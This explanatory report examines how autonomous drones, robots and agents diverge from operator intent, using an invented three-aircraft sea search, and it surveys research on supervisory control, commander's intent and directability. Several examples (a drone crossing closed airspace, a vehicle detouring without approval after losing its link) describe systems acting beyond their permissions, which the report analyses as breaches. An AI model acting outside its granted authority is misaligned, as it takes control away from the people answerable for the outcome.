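# Gaps between what operators intend and what autonomous systems do

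## Operators, autonomous systems and the ways they can diverge

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions. Uncrewed aircraft and boats, ground vehicles, warehouse robots and software agents can all be autonomous systems. The operator is the person who directs or supervises such systems during a task, and an autonomous asset is any vehicle, robot or agent that works for that person. Operators want particular outcomes within particular limits, while assets act on their instructions, settings and permissions and on the data they collect. The result is often what the operator meant, but an asset may also fail to do something the operator wanted and had allowed, or do something the operator did not want.

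Researchers who study human-machine systems do not seem to have agreed on names for these two gaps. Here, a missed opportunity is an action that the operator wanted and the rules permitted, and that the asset could have taken but did not. A violation is an action that the asset takes against the operator's intent, whether or not its permissions allow it. Neither term implies blame, because a badly worded instruction can cause either one even when the machine works exactly as designed.

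### From steering to supervising

In June 2026 a US Navy drone boat picked up two Army aviators near the Strait of Hormuz while one operator piloted it remotely, according to AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. When a person steers the boat this way, little is left to the machine's own control, and the operator can see and correct a wrong turn as long as the radio link and the camera keep working.

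This arrangement also needs a lot of people. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, wrote that the systems of their day needed several ground operators for each vehicle, and expected the ratio to reverse within two decades. Much of that has happened, at least in trials. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes engineering and operations, recounts trials by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications offline and satellite positioning unavailable. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a later field experiment that tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. At sea, Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, sees the start of a shift from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee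 several at once. Civil aviation law has been slower to change. In the United States, *GURU* notes, a person needs a waiver to fly, command or act as observer for more than one small drone at a time.

Directing several machines is a different job from steering one, and an older name for it is supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who helped found the field, described it in a 1987 chapter on robots for space. The human gives a computer goals, constraints, plans, contingencies and orders. The computer carries out the task using its own sensors, reports progress and difficulties, and sends raw data on request. One early motive was time delay, because a person steering a distant machine by joystick reacts to an old picture, whereas a supervisor can send a goal and leave the fine corrections to a computer on the spot. Sheridan also saw that one command station could supervise many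 robots.

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, list five steps in the supervisor's work: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. They also quote Sheridan's strict definition of supervisory control, in which the human sends commands intermittently while the computer runs the continuous loop of sensing and correcting. So nobody individually orders what the asset does between commands. Most of it will be what the operator would have ordered anyway. Missed opportunities and violations come from actions the operator would not have ordered, and these increase when several assets run at once, while the attention available for each asset shrinks.

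### What teaming adds

Many researchers now prefer the term human-autonomy teaming, which describes people and autonomous systems working interdependently towards a shared goal. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese gives the criteria behind a set of 76 empirical studies. A team must have two or more members working interdependently towards a common goal, and at least one must be an autonomous agent with its own role and a significant degree of agency. A soldier's map does not meet these criteria, however much the soldier relies on it. Neither does a group of people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders, as a committee argued in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022).

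The committee cites three principles from NASA researchers that show what the change of name is meant to bring: information about goals and reasons should flow both ways, the automation should make clear what it is doing and why, and the operator should be able to reassign functions during the task. Sheridan's subordinate computer already reported difficulties to its supervisor, so the new approach breaks with supervisory control less sharply than the two labels suggest. The third principle is the larger addition. Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervisory control tends to fix in advance who does what and lacks the flexibility to reallocate tasks when something unforeseen happens.

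*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a pilot's autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces the pilot's wingman. The autopilot does a narrow job, such as holding a heading the pilot has set, and the pilot can easily check it. The pilot cannot list beforehand everything the drone should do, but has to depend on it anyway. Showing people a system's reasons seems to help. In one experiment the paper cites, people complied with a route planner's proposed course change for a drone twice as often when they could see the reason for it, and their compliance no longer depended on how much they trusted the planner.

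The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates because he thinks it will mislead users about what the machines can do. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear whose goals the machines serve. The National Academies committee discussed his objection but kept the word "team" because it draws attention to coordination, while rejecting the inference that team members have equal authority. That seems right, because an aircraft and its operator can be interdependent, each having to adjust to what the other does, without the aircraft having any say over the purpose of the flight. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the closest collaboration that also has an element of social bonding, but neither of the two gaps depends on such a bond.

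The research has grown quickly, but most of it has not directly measured the gap between what operators want and what systems do. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* and found that they examined performance most often, followed by trust, explainability, decision-making and team processes. The gap can lower performance or damage trust, but neither measure isolates it. It may also be harder to identify in newer systems. Software agents built on large language models choose, order and revise their own steps as they work. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that, as a result, an understanding reached at the start of a task may not last until the end.

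### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

This report uses an invented example from here on. A small boat has failed to return to harbour. One operator ashore has three uncrewed aircraft, A, B and C, to search for it, and assigns each a strip of sea. Inside the search area, an aircraft may choose its own track, descend to a set height to inspect an object, and take over unsearched water in an adjacent strip. It must keep enough battery to return. Forty minutes into the search, the air traffic authority closes the eastern end of the area to uncrewed aircraft because a crewed helicopter needs to work there. The missing boat may well be inside the closed part.

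Aircraft C was about to search that end. It still has the ability to do so, meaning the necessary skill, equipment, information and time, because its camera and battery are as good as they were a minute earlier. But it has lost the authority, which is the right to act or to order an action. Delegated authority is the part of that right that an operator hands to a system, and operators cannot delegate authority they do not hold. Nobody at the shore station can reopen the airspace, so nobody there can authorize Aircraft C to search it.

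Control means directing what happens. If C's radio link drops, the operator still has the authority to recall it but not the ability, and the onboard software has control. Responsibility means answering for the result. It stays with people: the operator, the operator's employer, the manufacturer, and perhaps the official who drew the boundary.

People easily confuse these four, partly because in direct steering they mostly belong to the same person. In software operations, capability and authority can be separate. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of programs that look after computer services, points out that an agent with read-only access becomes more capable when it picks its own diagnostic queries, yet gains no authority to change anything. A simple controller, by contrast, may have authority to carry out one approved repair but no general ability to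 diagnose a fault. *SoK* (2026), which deals with AI in critical infrastructure such as power systems, warns that nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during an incident, because operators rely too much on the system's outputs or because the system acts faster than they can respond.

Authors use the word "control" in more than one sense. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) repeats a definition of control as the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and contrasts it with oversight, which is monitoring others without acting directly. This capacity combines ability and authority, as those terms are used in the search example. Missed opportunities arise when an operator or system has the capacity but doesn't use it. Suppose C abandons its strip at the boundary and leaves some open water unsearched. The operator assumes that B will take it over, but B's software is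 set to wait for an assignment. Each has the authority and ability to close the gap, but neither exercises that control, so the water stays unsearched.

It is unwise to design a system that gives an actor more authority than it can use well, and unfair to hold a person responsible for outcomes that person lacked the authority or ability to affect. The most unfair arrangement leaves a person fully to blame for a task the machine does entirely by itself.

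Authority also has levels. In an example from Saget and colleagues, a person might land a drone by hand, or the drone might land itself, either with no possibility of intervention or subject to the operator's veto. Someone must also have the authority to choose among these modes. If B's software may switch itself from proposing a new track to flying one without approval, the operator has delegated that choice as well as a strip of sea.

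### Eight cases

Any action that an asset might take falls into one of eight categories, depending on whether the operator wanted it, whether the asset had permission to take it, and whether the asset took it.

| Wanted? | Permitted? | Done? | Case | In the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Intended action | A leaves its track to inspect an orange object in open water. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Missed opportunity | B has battery to spare, but never moves over to the open water that C left unsearched. |
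| Yes | No | Yes | Unauthorised but welcome action | C crosses into the closed area and films the missing boat. |
| Yes | No | No | Wanted but forbidden action | C turns back at the boundary, although the current has probably carried the boat inside. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Violation inside permission | A descends over a yacht that the operator has already ruled out. |
| No | Yes | No | Permission rightly unused | A could inspect the yacht again and stays on its track. |
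| No | No | Yes | Violation outside permission | B takes a short cut through the closed area, across the helicopter's path. |
| No | No | No | Unwanted action, barred and avoided | B flies round the closed area. |

Calling this a missed opportunity also requires checking whether B was able to act, which the table does not show. If B had only enough battery to get home, it did not miss an opportunity.

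The two violations need different remedies. A software boundary that the aircraft cannot cross would have kept B out of the helicopter's path, but such a boundary would not have stopped A from descending over the yacht, because A was allowed to inspect objects and was doing so. Tighter permissions might have prevented the descent, but they would also have forbidden useful inspections.

C's successful trespass is a breach of authority, but it is not a violation in the sense defined above, because the operator is delighted with it. The same disposition in the aircraft would produce B's short cut in other circumstances, so an operator who judges the aircraft by the result alone will draw the wrong lesson.

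When C turns back, the aircraft is working correctly, and the gap is between what the operator wants and what the rules allow. Real operators often face this gap. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes drone flights in a disaster response whose operators had to keep the aircraft in direct view. This hampered some of the most valuable uses, such as covering long stretches of flooded highway or carrying supplies to isolated communities. The operator there needs a waiver or a new rule, and an aircraft that followed instructions better would not help. A new rule may be coming. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the US aviation regulator sent its final rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight for White House review on July 10, 2026. Under the proposed version, the regulator would have judged plans to fly several drones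 case by case, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

Permission can also change within minutes, and a group of assets may be slow to adjust. Saget and colleagues simulated an airbase patrolled by about a dozen small aircraft, which followed marks on a shared digital map roughly as ants follow scent. Each aircraft responded only to nearby marks, so the effect of a new no-fly zone took some time to spread to the rest of the base. In the sea search, a similar lag could leave B covering its strip as if C were still working in the east.

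Some events belong in two rows. If B spends ten minutes flying over water it has already searched, the repeat is an unwanted action, and searching the strip it neglected is a missed one. Anyone counting such cases has to say which action each count refers to, or they will count the same event twice.

The "wanted" column is the most important in the table and the least reliable. Operators normally intend limits as well as outcomes, so an operator who cares about the helicopter may not, on reflection, have wanted C to cross the boundary at all. The column allows only yes or no, so it cannot represent an operator who is indifferent or has not thought about the matter. What an operator wants can also change. Before the closure, this operator wanted the eastern end searched first. Afterwards, the best use of C may be to help B or to wait at the boundary in case the airspace reopens, and the operator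 may not have decided which when C has to turn.

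## What operator intent is and how it gets lost

Operator intent here means the outcome an operator wants, along with the priorities and limits that apply, whether or not the operator has stated them. This intent determines whether an action counts as a missed opportunity or a violation.

Intent has four parts: a goal, priorities, limits and reasons. In the sea search, the goal is to find the missing boat's crew alive. The priorities determine which aim gives way when two conflict. This operator would rather search the most likely areas quickly than photograph every floating object in detail. The limits rule out some ways of reaching the goal, such as flying near the crewed helicopter. The reasons explain the other parts. The operator wants speed because people do not survive long in cold water. If a radio call confirmed that the crew were dry in a life raft, speed would matter less, but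 the goal would stay the same.

Intent differs from an order because a subordinate can obey an order exactly and still defeat its purpose. Holder (2017), in *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, points out that a plan sets out steps, whereas intent leaves room to change them. Unlike a preference, intent involves commitment, so an operator may prefer to search with ten aircraft but intend to search with three. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, borrows the idea of commitment from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes intentions as relatively stable attitudes that guide further reasoning about what to do.

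US Army doctrine, as quoted by Holder, defines a "commander's intent" as a statement of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define success. The definition doesn't include priorities, but they seem to help. Holder describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues (2007) that compared statements prescribing courses of action with statements giving priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. Explicit priorities improved both shared interpretation and the ability to adapt.

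### Three hard cases

Suppose an operator never told a drone to keep away from people in the water, but would have if asked, because a drone hovering over a swimmer can drown out the shouts that a lifeboat crew is listening for. This limit is part of the operator's intent because it follows from a goal and reasons the operator already had. The operator may have no view on other matters, such as whether the drone turns left or right at the end of a track, and nobody should invent one afterwards. In the doubtful cases between these, evidence from before the event deserves more weight than what the operator remembers wanting after something has gone wrong.

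Intent can also change while an aircraft is still carrying out an earlier version of it. When the authority closes the eastern end of the search area, the operator's intent changes immediately, but C's instructions change only when a message arrives. Until then, C may violate the operator's current intent by following the last instruction it received. The remedy is to get the message to C faster. A useful record would give both the time the intent changed and the time the aircraft received the message.

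Intent is harder to define when the operator would choose differently with the system's information. Suppose the operator sends B along the northern edge of its strip, and B's infrared camera then detects a warm spot to the south. If B stays on the northern edge, it obeys the order but works against the intent, because the operator's goal, priorities and limits are unchanged and only the best route is different. If B instead picks up a distress call from a second boat, the operator might or might not change the goal. B has no existing intent to follow about the second boat, and any guess would replace the operator's decision with a calculation. It therefore seems best to define intent as what the operator actually intends, and to require a system to report information that could change the goal. Schneider similarly represents the operator's priorities whether or not they suit the situation.

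### A baseline from human subordinates

Intent can get lost when someone formulates it, communicates it, interprets it or puts it into practice. Shattuck, a researcher on military command, listed these four stages. In an experiment published in 2000, which Holder also describes, Shattuck measured how much intent gets lost between people who share a language, a profession and years of training.

Four US Army battalions took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. An investigator wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their missions but could still serve the battalion commander's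 larger aims. In the other, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, then judged what the company commanders said they would do.

Sixteen company commanders with two reports each made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 answers as matching their intent, which is 53%. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by coincidence. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Removing all six leaves 11 of 32, the often-quoted 34%. (Holder gives 52% and 32%, which do not fit the counts.)

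The stricter figure may undercount successes, because commanders state their intent so that subordinates can choose their own methods, and a different decision that serves the commander's aim is arguably a success. Removing only the three coincidences leaves 14 of 32, or 44%. By any of these counts, misunderstanding was common. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and there was no link in the data between time served and matching answers.

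Those who matched first established where friendly and enemy forces were, and they referred to the intent statement. Those who did not match generally ignored it. Some kept to their assigned mission when a nearby event had endangered the larger aim, some would not act without more information, and some disagreed with their superiors about what a term such as "delay" meant. Sixteen people are too few to give a precise rate, and the plan was deliberately disrupted in both reports, so the figures describe surprises, which are when intent matters, and not routine work. The company that has finished early is in much the same position as B with battery to spare, and the blocked company is like C at the closed boundary.

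### How much a machine has to interpret

Holder arranged robot behaviours by how much interpretation and background knowledge they require. The last column gives examples of these behaviours in the sea search.

| Behaviour | What the robot has to work out | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| Basic command | The exact path | "Fly to this point and watch." |
| Ambiguous reference | Which object or place the person means | "Look behind that ship." |
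| Performance condition | What a manner of acting requires | "Search without disturbing the fishing boats." |
| Determining the task | Which objects and actions serve a goal | "Look for any sign of the crew." |
| Adapting to events | When to change or leave an assignment | A breaks off its track to stay with a swimmer. |
| Several people | Whose input counts, and who needs what | The operator and a lifeboat skipper ask for different things. |
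| Little human input | Which tasks would best serve the mission | The aircraft search overnight with almost no new instructions. |

In the first three rows, the robot is given its task and has some freedom in how to do it. Holder argues that a real test of intent begins only with the fourth row, where the robot has to go beyond the task information. To look for signs of the crew, A needs to distinguish a lifejacket from a fishing float and have some rule for how sure to be before it moves on. To adapt, it also needs a ranking of tasks, knowledge of how a mission usually unfolds and some way to detect that the plan is failing. Shattuck's company commanders faced this kind of problem, and their decisions often failed to match their commander's intent.

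The range comes from a literature review and discussions with soldiers, and Holder did not test robots against it. Holder also concedes that behaviours early in the list may be harder than later ones in a particular application, and that dealing with several people is a separate problem rather than a further step. The report predates today's large language models, which have made it much more practical to instruct machines in ordinary speech. This helps most with ambiguous references and less with adaptation, where the missing information is often a priority the operator never stated.

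### Operationalized Intent

Schneider tried to represent intent in a form that software could compute with. The framework, Operationalized Intent, separates why, what and how. In a surveillance flight, the why is the mission, the what is a series of tasks such as finding a target and keeping it in view, and the how includes height, speed and distance. The framework represents the how. Schneider expects operators to state the what directly and regards the why as generally irrelevant to current software agents.

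It does this with two lists. The first ranks "quality goals", which describe how the work should be done and which a system may trade against each other. The second contains constraints, each marked as normal, enforced (currently restricting behaviour) or overridden. An operator can override a soft constraint, such as a minimum altitude when the aircraft has to land, but not a hard one. "Operate safely" does not work well as a quality goal, since nobody expects a system to trade safety away. Schneider splits it into a constraint against passing critical thresholds and a quality goal of staying within the normal range. A separate program estimates the ranking and sends it to all the other agents, so that they don't each have to estimate it.

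For the sea search, the operator might rank five quality goals in this order: search the most likely areas first, see small objects clearly, conserve battery, keep a strong radio link and avoid disturbing other vessels. Hard constraints would keep the aircraft out of closed airspace and reserve enough battery for the return. A soft constraint would set a minimum height, which the operator could override for an inspection. After the closure, the operator might tell C to wait at the boundary and make conserving battery the top goal. C could then choose an economical speed and height without further instructions.

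Neither list would have sent B into the open water that C left unsearched, because moving there is a new task and Schneider leaves tasks to explicit orders. The lists also would not have kept A from descending over the yacht, because A's software had no record that the operator had ruled the yacht out, and a general ranking cannot include that information. Designers also fix the goals and constraints before the mission, so only the ranking and the statuses can change during it.

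Schneider tested whether operators' rankings of quality goals follow the situation closely enough for a program to estimate them. Four pilots and three sensor operators from the Michigan Air National Guard, who averaged 1,489 flight hours on remotely piloted aircraft, flew three simulated missions. In one, a generator failure interrupted the opening area search. At several points in each mission, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked the operator to rank nine goals, including time aloft, manoeuvrability and search effectiveness.

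To compare two rankings, Schneider added up the number of places each goal had moved and divided by the largest possible total, which is 40 for nine goals. Scores range from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for the most different ones. Swapping the first and last goals scores 0.4, and two random rankings score about 0.67 on average. In the five-goal search example, battery conservation moves up two places and two other goals each drop one, for a total of four places out of a possible twelve, or 0.33.

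Each operator's priorities changed considerably over a mission, with the largest difference between two of their rankings typically above 0.4. The operators also differed from one another. At 12 of 19 comparable moments, the typical difference between two people's rankings was significantly above 0.4, although at 17 of the 19 they agreed more than chance would predict. Agreement necessarily improved when Schneider left out the operators who differed most. Schneider concludes that with more training a single model could probably serve everyone in a role. For now, an asset that uses a typical operator's priorities would often have the wrong ones for its own operator.

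Schneider then trained a program to estimate the rankings from mission data such as fuel level and distance to restricted airspace. On missions held back from training, its estimates were typically 0.40 to 0.45 away from the operator's real ranking, about as far as operators' rankings were from each other. The best version also took the operator's identity and stated top priority as inputs, but it did not adjust when the generator failed, although the data recorded the failure. Schneider did not test the constraint list or measure whether agents that used the rankings would have carried out the missions better. An operator could also set the ranking by hand, using it to direct the agents as well as to describe intent.

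### Inferring intent from behaviour

Such estimates are a form of intent inference, working out what people want from their behaviour and circumstances instead of asking them. Work in the 1980s led to prototype "associates" that adjusted aircraft systems to the goals they inferred from a pilot's inputs. Schneider reviewed about twenty inference systems and found that most estimated what people were trying to do or would do next, while only one concentrated on why they were doing it. Chris Miller, who had worked on a helicopter associate, later argued that automatic inference is prone to error and that operators should call up named plans explicitly.

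The newer *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) applies inference to search and rescue. Its simulator has one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle, and it logs the operator's choice of camera, steering commands and use of automation. The researchers then sort these events into levels, from physical actions up to the operator's understanding of the mission. In their demonstration, debris blocks the ground vehicle, and the operator steers round it without the aircraft's help to save time.

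An operator who distrusted the aircraft, or had forgotten about it, could leave the same log. A system that offered help would need to distinguish between these explanations, because a reminder would help the forgetful operator but irritate the hurried one. Prem Maben and colleagues are working towards a model that assigns probabilities to different intents and updates them as the operator acts. So far they have demonstrated the logging and analysis but have not presented results from participants.

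### Mission orders for machines

An operator could state their intent explicitly, as military leaders do under mission command. In this approach, which goes back to the Prussian army, leaders set out their intent, the risk they accept and the outcome they want, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving uncrewed systems orders of this kind.

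"Meaningful human command" is a proposed replacement for "meaningful human control", a principle from the debate over autonomous weapons that requires a person to oversee a system's actions and be able to intervene. Such oversight needs a working communications link, which an enemy can jam, and time to react, which combat may not allow. Under meaningful human command, a person keeps authority over the mission and is responsible for its outcome, while the machine makes local decisions within tested bounds.

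A fictional story illustrates the proposal. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the partly covered one, putting concealment ahead of speed. The commander also asks for a report and a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval, which the commander gives afterwards.

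Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working properly. They also describe it as originally unapproved, so it was unauthorised but welcome, like C's successful trespass. Losing the link gave the vehicle more freedom just when nobody could correct it. Allowing more freedom when the link is lost may be the right rule when a patient is dying, but the commander should choose that rule beforehand.

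Some of the conditions that make mission orders work between people may not hold for machines. Hepworth and colleagues examine six: mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk. By their account, Robert Bunker judged in 2020 that trust did not apply to machines, acceptance of risk did, and the other four applied in part. They change those four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They base this change mainly on the story, whose writers chose how the vehicle behaves.

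The lack of mutual trust may matter less than it seems. Human subordinates use their initiative partly because they expect their superiors to back them, and a machine doesn't need that reassurance. The commander still needs reason to trust the machine, which testing can provide, at least for conditions that resemble the tests.

Shared understanding is a more serious problem. Hepworth and colleagues themselves write that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". In the story, the vehicle repeats the mission, route and main constraints to the commander before leaving. This would catch a wrong destination or a missing limit. But Shattuck's company commanders had also briefed their orders back, and when events changed, many still made different choices from those their superiors expected.

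Mission orders work best for machines when a programmer can turn them into end states and limits. The 5% limit is easy to encode, but the right response to the fallen tree depends on whether the commander set that limit to protect the patient, avoid the enemy or stay informed, and the number does not include that reason. Disciplined initiative therefore requires the reasons behind the limits, the part of intent that Schneider's framework leaves out.

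Risk acceptance deserves a lower rating than either assessment gives it. A machine can calculate the chance that enemy forces will detect it on each route, but someone who can answer for the result should decide whether to accept that chance on behalf of a wounded soldier. In the story, the commander makes that decision.

Shattuck's method could test these conditions better than a story can. In the sea search, an experimenter could tell the operator that B has finished its strip early, record what the operator expects B to do, and then give B's software the same situation. The experimenter could then compare the expected action with the actual one. If the software also records its reasons, comparing those with the operator's would help separate real matches from coincidences.

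## Directability: what an operator can change, when and how finely

Directability is the degree to which an operator can change what a system does, in time and in the detail the task needs. An operator may know what an aircraft should do next but have no way to make it do so. In the sea search, the operator has the authority to keep Aircraft A away from the yacht, but also needs a command that can do it.

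### From two requirements to three

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) sets out two basic requirements for machines that work with people. Observability means users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods objected to the habit of blaming "human error" whenever people and machines together performed badly. They argued that many such combinations work only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with machines that reveal little and are hard to influence.

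Two years later, Klein, Woods and colleagues listed directability fourth among ten challenges for making automation a team player. *Ten challenges for making automation a ‘team player’ in joint human-agent activity* (2020), a summary of their paper, explains that people in a joint activity must be able to influence one another as it unfolds. Predictability, which Christoffersen and Woods had included in observability, became a separate challenge, because people can plan their actions only if they can predict what others will do.

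*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) combines the three properties into a method for designing robots that work closely with people. It defines directability as the ability to direct the behaviour of others and to be directed by them. This covers orders and weaker influences such as suggestions and warnings, so B directs the operator when it reports a low battery and the operator calls it home. The broad definition is useful for designing a team, but missed opportunities and violations concern what the asset does, so "directability" here refers only to the operator's influence on the asset.

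Johnson and colleagues also warn against maximising any of the three properties. Too much information can be as harmful as too little, and the designer's aim is to provide enough of each property for the work that people and machines do together.

### Three properties that can come apart

A system can have one of these properties almost without the others. Suppose A sends back live video, its position and its battery level, but picks its next track by a rule that nobody ashore knows and accepts no commands until it lands. The operator can observe A but cannot predict or change what it does. If B's radio fails completely while B is flying a fixed pattern of parallel lines, the operator can work out where B will be in ten minutes but cannot see or redirect it. If C loses its transmitter but not its receiver, the operator can send it to another strip without knowing where it is or which tracks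 it will choose when it arrives.

The separation is least clear for C, because a command is useful only if the operator can predict roughly what C will do in response. Directability therefore requires some predictability. It doesn't require observability, but an operator who cannot see C will seldom know when to redirect it.

In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a DARPA competition held in simulation in 2013, teams remotely operated a humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Johnson's team recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back, but the script often failed because the robot did not always position its hand correctly and could not check its own grasp. The team then ran the script one step at a time and displayed each action in advance. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but could only abort the script and record another.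 The script became dependable enough to use when the operator could also modify, repeat or skip the next action.

During the competition, the team used an average of ten scripts in each of five hose runs. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused nine times to check a script's progress and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time. The team finished first of 26, with 52 points against 39 for the runner-up.

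The ranking is weak evidence for directability because the teams also differed in their walking software, their displays and the skill of their operators. The script's history is better evidence, although Johnson and colleagues describe the early failures without counting them. Displaying each step in advance made the robot observable and predictable, but that was not enough.

### What, how finely, how fast and at what effort

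Calling a system "directable" conveys little until someone specifies what the operator can change. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) list requirements in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, which they wrote for MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. They reason that people are accountable for how the system performs, and so must be able to stop it, change its course or take over. Their requirements cover several kinds of change, and the table adds examples from the search.

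| What the operator can change | In the search |
|---|---|
| Priorities | Put the most likely areas ahead of saving battery. |
| Tasks | Send B to the water that C left unsearched. |
| Constraints | Raise the minimum height near fishing boats. |
| Assumptions | Correct the speed of the current that the software uses to predict drift. |
| Method | Have A fly a spiral around a piece of wreckage. |
| Level of automation | Have B ask before it changes track. |
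| Who has control | Stop A, or fly it by hand. |

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) also includes the robot's model of its surroundings among the things an operator can change. If an operator tells A "that object is the yacht we checked", A will act differently because it has better information, even though its orders, limits and priorities stay the same.

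How finely an operator can control a system also matters. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) describes a spectrum from infrequent or gross control to continuous and fine control. This combines frequency and precision, which can vary separately. An operator who moves a single waypoint by 50 metres once an hour has fine but infrequent control, while an emergency stop is the coarsest possible command but should be available at every moment. Continuous, fine control is also not an ideal, because it amounts to steering the aircraft, and one person cannot steer three aircraft at once.

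A better arrangement is to offer coarse commands for ordinary use and keep fine ones in reserve. Johnson's team let its operator drag a virtual arm into position on the screen, and software then calculated the robot's joint angles. The operator gave 99% of arm commands this way in the hose task. The other 1% set individual joints directly, and three of the five runs would have failed without them, so frequency of use alone is a poor basis for deciding which controls to remove.

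Speed should be measured from the moment something changes to the moment the asset behaves differently. Suppose the authority closes the eastern end when C is 600 metres away and flying towards it at 20 metres per second. C will cross the boundary in 30 seconds. The operator takes 10 seconds to read the notice and 12 to redraw C's strip, and the planner takes 10 to compute a new route. The total is 32 seconds, so C enters the closed area. With a "hold" button that takes 2 seconds to find and press, C would stop advancing after 12 seconds, 360 metres short of the boundary.

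Some actions happen too fast for an operator to control remotely. The organisers of the robotics competition imposed a communications delay of at least half a second, and Johnson's team concluded that an operator could do little to keep the robot balanced. The team focused instead on making the walking software reliable.

The effort each command takes limits an operator who has several assets. A command that needs a minute of full attention may be acceptable with one aircraft, but with three, the other two go unsupervised during that minute. McDermott and colleagues therefore ask for simple ways to enter and edit constraints, and for a switch that turns automation on or off quickly. They also want a set of constraints rich enough for operators to describe their needs accurately. These requirements conflict, because every additional option makes the right one harder to find.

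### Finding a missing control

Johnson and colleagues use interdependence analysis to identify, before any flight, which controls a task will need. The analyst first breaks the task into steps and lists the capacities each step requires, including knowledge and perception as well as physical skills. The analyst then names a performer and one or more possible supporters for each step, and gives each of them a colour.

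The colours mean different things for performers and supporters. For a performer, green means it can do the task, yellow means it is less than fully reliable, orange means it can do part of the task but needs help, and red means it cannot do the task. For a supporter, green means its help could make the work more efficient, yellow means its help could make the work more reliable, orange means its help is necessary, and red means it cannot help. The analyst repeats the exercise with other performers, because the best division of work may change with the situation.

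One step in the search is deciding whether to descend and inspect an object. With A as the performer and the operator as the supporter, the analysis might look like this.

| Capacity required | Aircraft A | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an object from search height | Yellow: it misses some small ones | Yellow: can watch the video as well |
| Recognise the object | Yellow: it confuses lifejackets with fishing floats | Yellow: can judge the picture |
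| Know whether anyone has ruled the object out | Orange: it stores its own inspections but not the operator's decisions | Orange: has the missing information |
| Descend to the set height | Green | Red: cannot help |

The orange pair shows where the step depends on the operator, and the analyst uses it to derive what each side needs. The operator has to see which object A has selected (observability). A has to announce the descent before starting it, so that the operator can rely on having a chance to respond (predictability). The operator's response then has to change what A does about that object (directability).

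Suppose the shore station lets the operator redraw a strip, set a minimum height or recall an aircraft, but not mark a single object as ruled out. Raising the minimum height would block every inspection, and redrawing the strip around the yacht would leave the water near it unsearched. The analysis reveals this missing control without anyone having to wait for A to descend over the yacht.

The remedy could follow a design by Terrence Fong that Johnson and colleagues use as an example. Fong's robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable. When in doubt, it sent a picture to a handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, and if nobody answered in time, it decided for itself. A could send a picture of the yacht with a button labelled "ignore this object", and the instruction could go to B and C too. The designer would have to choose what A does if no answer comes.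 Descending seems the better default because it wastes only a few minutes, whereas flying on could mean leaving a survivor behind.

Johnson and colleagues insist on checking each remedy for its effect on everything else. Here, three aircraft that asked about every float would soon overwhelm the operator, so they should ask only when unsure. The yacht will also move, so a mark fixed to the map would soon be in the wrong place. Johnson's team had a similar problem with a virtual hose that the operator placed on the display to show the robot where the real one was. The two drifted apart, and the operator had to adjust the virtual hose 34 times after first placing it.

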